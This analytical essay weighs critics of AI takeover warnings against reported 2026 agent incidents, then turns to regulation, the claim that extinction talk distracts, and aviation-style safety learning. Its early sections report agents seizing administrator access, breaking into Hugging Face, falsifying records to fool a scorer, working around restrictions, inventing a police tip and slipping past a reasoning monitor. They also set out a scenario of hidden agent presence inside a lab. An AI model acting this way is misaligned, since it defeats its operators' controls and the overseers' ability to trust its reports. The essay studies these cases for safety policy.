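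One of these cases fits Cummings's "incompetent AI" better than any theory of takeover. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. The model had made up this witness statement, which reached the police because the model was an agent and not just a chatbot.

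### A failure of containment, or agents pursuing goals?

Much of this looks like ordinary bad engineering. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, told them to hack, turned off the safeguards meant to block hacking, and connected them to a shared system through which they could reach one another. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to that system, and on 4 July their activity brought it down. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given them access, wiped the system and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages through it again the next day, and within a week they had regained administrator access. OpenAI was repeating aviation's old fly-fix-fly approach. In STAMP's terms, its managers got feedback that a control had failed and restarted the process with much of the hazard still in place.

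Anthropic made comparable mistakes. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. None of the instructions in its four incidents specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop but had no way to do so, a design fault that human-factors specialists would recognise.

Khlaaf's remark in August that such agents were only doing their assigned work draws on this part of the account. She is right that the companies are responsible. But if she meant the remark literally, it conflicts with the records, which show that OpenAI's instructions prohibited what its agents did and that the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. Cummings wrote both of her papers before the July break-in, so neither deals with it.

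Better containment would have kept the agents from reaching real systems, but poor containment doesn't explain why they attacked those systems once they could. The AISI runs are the clearest evidence of this, since their internet connection was left open deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to both an operational security failure and problems with the models' behaviour. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise expect that better security alone won't prevent a repeat.

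Impossible tasks are a more promising explanation for this behaviour, because an agent that can't succeed honestly has only cheating left to try. Removing such tasks from the tests would probably reduce the cheating, but it wouldn't help much outside the laboratory, where customers will unknowingly ask for impossible things every day. Anthropic thinks its worst cases are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and that seems plausible. But the October cases are a reason for caution, since some occurred during the company's internal use and Claude still tended to work around restrictions it encountered.

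The two readings are therefore more compatible than they seem. A safety engineer would say that an agent's tendency to break rules is a hazard and that poor containment let this hazard lead to a loss. The sceptics' third claim fails on either reading, because in both cases AI acted against restrictions that its operators had set. It did so while pursuing tasks those operators had assigned, so its disobedience was narrower than the word "rogue" suggests.

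All of this evidence has passed through the companies concerned. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits, chose which dates were in scope and could redact non-public information. METR didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. It also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Commenters on LessWrong objected to these terms, and one asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers trace the causes. Cummings similarly complains that makers of self-driving cars don't share accident reports the way airlines learned to.

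### How close did the agents come to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives the most alarming assessment, writing in a personal capacity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared the break-in with the simpler cheating of six months earlier and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears a sequence in which agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company hands over more and more of its work, and governments come to depend on the results.

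"More than 50% of the way" is an impression, since nobody knows how long the way is or whether the second half is harder. But parts of her sequence have now happened. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without permission and passed projects on to successors when their own time ran out. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified some of their apparent activity, though only in small and fairly obvious trials. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that people could outwit AI through teamwork looks weaker after July.

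The incident also supports the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain access and avoid correction. These agents were only trying to get a pass mark, and to do so they collected passwords, took over computers and tampered with their own records.

The incidents lack an aim that extends beyond the task. Anthropic found no goals in its incidents other than the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, but the reasoning METR saw about falsifying records was directed at the automated scorer, not people. The agents also left over 70,000 messages where investigators could read them. Cotra concedes that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, although she thinks they easily could have. They also didn't put their own survival first, since some gave up their chances for the group.

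People also regained control of Hugging Face without much struggle. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some of the agents that lost access noted this and waited. It is less clear how OpenAI fared inside its own network, because agents kept compromising its systems after 13 July and METR was not asked to investigate that period.

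The monitoring results are less reassuring than the outcome. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. But one that reads an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 was apparently not trying to deceive the monitor. None of these incidents tested the monitors against an agent that was, which would be harder to catch.

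Cotra has at least made a prediction that could prove wrong. At the end of August 2026, she expected that the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company by the end of February 2027. Agents with that ability might not try, and if one succeeded, it might not be discovered by then.

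## Does talk of extinction obstruct the safety rules these critics want?

The critics want governments to regulate AI roughly as they already regulate dangerous machines. Some add that warnings of extinction get in the way by drawing attention from dangers that regulators could deal with now. The critics made most of their proposals before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they mainly had cars, aircraft and weapons in mind.

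### What the critics ask for

Cummings has made the most detailed proposals. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, she calls on regulators to set operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issue permits based on those boundaries. A robotaxi company might, for example, get a permit for certain streets, speeds and weather, and need another before its cars could use freeways. Where AI is clearly dangerous, she thinks agencies should set limits instead of waiting for industry to suggest a solution.

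Agencies would need staff who understand the technology, and she says that American transport departments, the Department of Defense and other agencies don't have enough of them. She suggests raising pay, placing officials in university labs, rewarding professors who serve in government, and offering scholarships to students who agree to work there for a few years.

She also wants regulation to cover maintenance. A model trained on one city's buses may fail in a city with different buses, a problem engineers call model drift, so a certificate from the first city would be weak evidence that the model is safe in the second.

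In her 2025 weapons paper, Cummings also proposes a national research programme on predicting hallucinations, a new science of testing and certifying neural networks, and physical test ranges. Developers could use the ranges to expose systems to rare and difficult situations under controlled conditions. Ranges would be very expensive, so she suggests that governments and companies share the cost. She values mandatory crash reports because nobody knew how common phantom braking was until data collection began.

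Her case for test ranges is partly historical. By her count, military drones took 30 years to reach the battlefield, from 1965 to 1995, and commercial drones arrived after 41 years. Self-driving cars had four years of military research and six of commercial development before their first limited service. Generative AI had six years of commercial development, from a 2014 paper to GPT-3 in 2020, and no military development. She argues that cars and chatbots skipped most of the stage at which engineers test a technology until they know how it fails, and that the public now bears the risk of that testing. The dates are debatable, since research on neural networks is much older than 2014, and drones may also have taken so long because computers were slow. But a short test period is a good reason to expect undiscovered faults.

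The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's conditions for AI in critical applications overlap with hers, as do some proposals from outside the two professions. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, recommends a confidential database of AI near misses, like the one in aviation, and independent bodies to audit models and try to replicate developers' claims.

### Cummings on bans and pauses

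Cummings has opposed a pause, called for a moratorium and then argued against outright bans, all within three years. Her positions cover different things.

| Year | What the position covers | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI in general | No ban and no pause, but more government oversight |
| 2025 | Generative AI that controls or guides weapons | A moratorium until hallucinations are predictable and developers have real-world test facilities |
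| 2026 | AI of all kinds in weapons | Strict governance and testing, not outright bans |

These positions are consistent as written. Someone can oppose stopping all AI and still want to keep one kind out of one use, and a moratorium that ends when developers meet certain conditions isn't an outright ban. In her 2026 Geneva paper, Cummings still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. She argues against a total ban there on the grounds that civilian products use the same AI, and that argument also covers older techniques such as computer vision.

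They become harder to reconcile because one sentence in the 2025 paper extends the moratorium to every safety-critical system. She considers medical transcription high-risk, for instance, because an invented phrase in a patient's record can lead to the wrong treatment. If governments applied this rule strictly, they would have to halt many products that people already use. That would be much narrower than a pause on all AI, but far broader than a rule about weapons.

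The moratorium, which Cummings intends to be temporary, would also become permanent if researchers can't learn to predict when hallucinations are likely. She thinks they might learn to do this, but that nobody can eliminate hallucinations.

Cummings's 2023 objection to a pause doesn't address the best-known proposal of that year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have left existing AI in use, including the AI in cars. Cummings doesn't name the letter. She supports the moratorium on weapons because developers can't predict how the system will fail and a failure could be very serious, and a reader who accepts those reasons could apply them to the pause too. She would have to reply that the feared disaster isn't credible, which brings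 the argument back to what AI will be able to do.

### Khlaaf's distraction claim

In *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, published in The New York Times in October 2023, the journalist Julia Angwin wrote that regulators were neglecting self-driving cars. She quoted Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, who called theories of doom "a distraction tactic to make people chase an infinite amount of risks". Angwin added that many regulators "remain distracted" by far-fetched disasters. Her example was the British government, which was about to host an AI safety summit and had reportedly put people worried about extinction in charge of its AI task force.

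The word "tactic" implies that somebody is distracting people on purpose, and proving that would take evidence about motives. A company's deliberate distraction could fail, and sincere warnings could still distract people. The effect is easier to test than the motive, but showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough. Talk of extinction must have caused attention to present harms to fall, or to grow less than it otherwise would have.

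*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal step in one common form of the argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it is less clear whether they need talk of extinction to do so.

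The claim also covers the attention of the public, researchers and regulators. Each group has limited time, and talk of extinction could distract one without distracting the others.

### Public attention

The best test so far concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

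Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The main results for people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group, were as follows.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
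| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. Only one figure in the last three rows shows the decline expected if they had also distracted people. That decline, in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. The larger third study didn't reproduce the decline, so the decline was probably due to chance.

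The experiments therefore count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They don't show what happens when attention is scarce, because participants could rate every risk highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, also treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question.

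Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### Research effort

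Extinction doesn't dominate published research on AI safety either. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers collected by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a blurred image leads a classifier to the wrong answer. Next came lack of monitoring, poorly specified systems and lack of control. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction and includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh later wrote that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

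The method partly explains this result. The search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard term in papers about noisy data. The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where people worried about a takeover publish much of their work. A paper can also be relevant to a takeover without mentioning extinction. The category for lack of control, for example, includes agents whose goals differ from what people want.

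*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) corrected some of this by adding papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, published up to July 2025. Poorly specified systems were now the most common topic in safety research. But instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, were among the most frequent concerns within the monitoring category, so the takeover argument was more prominent than in the earlier review.

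Safety and ethics papers still had a good deal in common. Both covered opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and the safety papers became more similar to the ethics papers over time. Their interests may be converging, though the paper acknowledges that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. The number of papers on each side depends on which conferences and organisations the study included, so the similar totals aren't evidence of equal effort.

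Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named an existential threat as their greatest worry. Someone who worries most about misinformation may still consider extinction a serious risk, so the share who take it seriously could be much higher.

These counts make it hard to argue that safety research has abandoned the ordinary failures Cummings and Khlaaf care about. But they can't rule out that warnings of extinction have distracted researchers from those failures, because they don't measure money or working hours and can't show what researchers would have studied without the warnings.

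### Regulators' time

Angwin's complaint was about self-driving cars, so their regulator, NHTSA, is a fair place to look for signs that talk of extinction distracts from safety rules. The agency has too little capacity. It reportedly had 554 employees in January 2026, 30% fewer than its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

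The timing doesn't fit the distraction claim. *NHTSA culls 4% of staff as DOGE cuts hit auto safety agency* (Charniga and Lawrence, 2025) reports that NHTSA said it had grown by 30% under President Biden. Its staffing peaked a year after the extinction statement. It began losing staff in 2025, when the Trump administration was making cuts across the government. NHTSA first lost 4% of its employees, and then more than a quarter took or planned to take financial incentives to leave, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. The law firm Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025, so the agency kept working, though the count doesn't show how thorough the investigations were.

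NHTSA's delays began before the debate over extinction. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered 22 new rules from the agency. By 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, it had issued six of them, all late. The Congressional Research Service attributes such delays to technical complexity, cost, political priorities and lack of resources.

Political priorities have since changed, and some of the rules now under way resemble what Cummings wanted. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). According to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda, on an Office of Management and Budget website, the tests should cover the areas in which a car may drive itself, which is close to an operating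 boundary. The rulemaking followed failures on the road, including Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and others that repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

Other decisions go against what safety advocates want. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, two years later than planned, to meet a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. The dispute reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) was unrelated to fear of extinction: the agency's head blamed slow technical progress, while a safety group called the delay unnecessary.

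Angwin's British example doesn't show a trade-off either. The summit took place in November 2023, and in May 2024 Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which set up a legal framework for self-driving cars.

Talk of extinction more plausibly obstructs these rules by competing for experts than for space on the policy agenda. Cummings says very few experts are technically competent and willing to work for the government. If so, a new institute for extreme risks may hire someone who would otherwise have regulated medical software. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Training and recruiting more such experts, as Cummings proposes, would reduce the competition.

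Talk of extinction could also obstruct safety rules by making them look foolish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that people who reject predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general. This is a reasonable worry about some lawmakers, but mocking those predictions could have the same effect. A lawmaker who is told that AI safety is hysteria may see no need for Cummings's permits.

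### Which measures would also reduce catastrophic risk?

Even if the critics are wrong about AI takeover, their proposals would help against some catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing kinds of AI could increase existential risk from other sources. A rule that keeps unreliable AI out of nuclear command, for example, makes it less likely that a false alarm will start a war. Cummings and people worried about extinction largely share the same priorities on that danger.

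Takeover is a harder test, because the critics designed their measures for systems with a known use.

| Measure | How it could help against a takeover | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits and permits | Keeps agents away from networks and equipment they don't need | An agent may find a way around the limit |
| Incident reporting | Reveals early signs, such as agents evading restrictions | Someone must notice the incident first |
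| Test ranges | Shows dangerous behaviour before release | The agent may behave differently in a test, or get out |
| Competent regulators | Lets the government check companies' safety claims | Staff also need legal access to unreleased models |
| Certification before deployment | Puts the burden of proof on the developer | Comes too late if the danger starts in training or internal use |

Competent regulators are the most useful measure on the list for both purposes, because every other measure depends on people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Incident reporting is also valuable. A legal duty to look for and report incidents might have brought Anthropic's to light before OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

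Test ranges are less straightforward, because a range for software agents is surrounded by other software instead of the fence and empty land around a drone range. The Hugging Face break-in began in what was supposed to be an isolated test. An agent's behaviour is also hard to interpret when it may have classified its situation as a test, as with Mythos 5.

Existing standards don't apply neatly to general-purpose AI either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that experts wrote them for narrow AI, and that the most advanced developers' safety practices often don't fit them or may even undermine them. Aviation regulators certify a fixed design, but an AI developer may replace a general-purpose model before a regulator finishes testing it.

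### Learning when the first accident may be the last

Kasirzadeh uses aviation's history to answer the objection that fixes for today's AI won't work for superintelligence. She points out that aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. She accepts that AI poses fundamentally different challenges, but thinks the same gradual approach could guide its regulation.

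Whether it could depends partly on how many failures are irreversible. Suppose engineers must learn from n serious failures before a technology is safe, and that each has an independent probability f of being one that nobody can recover from. The chance of completing the lessons is:

(1 − f)^n

In aviation f is effectively zero, because the industry survives every crash. If f were 1% and engineers needed 100 failures, they would have a 37% chance of getting through them all. With 20 failures the chance would be 82%. Nobody knows either number for AI, but the formula shows why a small share of irreversible failures can undermine a method that has worked well for aircraft. Engineers could improve the odds by learning more from each failure or by making failures easier to reverse.

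Aviation's reporting systems collect near misses because the same mistake may cause a crash next time. An AI agent that escapes a test environment without doing lasting harm offers a similar warning, but the warning helps only if the developer acts on it. OpenAI had such a warning days before the attack on Hugging Face, but it restarted its hacking test.

If NHTSA's delay takes effect, carmakers will have seven years to comply with the emergency braking rule, and brakes in 2031 will still work much like those of 2024. But by the time a regulator has written a rule based on one AI model's failures, companies may be using newer models that fail in other ways.

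Price asks why people shouldn't care about both near-term and long-term risks. The two call for some different rules. Regulators can handle failures people can recover from by allowing limited use, collecting reports and tightening the limits. But if people couldn't recover from a failure, regulators need the evidence before anyone takes the risk, as Cummings demands for generative AI in weapons.

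She also recognises that this demand is awkward. She thinks nobody could make a neural network ready for such use through simulation alone, because its hidden faults emerge only in the real world. A test range is a sensible compromise for a drone, but exposing an AI capable of taking over to realistic conditions might itself cause a disaster. Developers would have to test weaker models and hope the results held for the stronger one.
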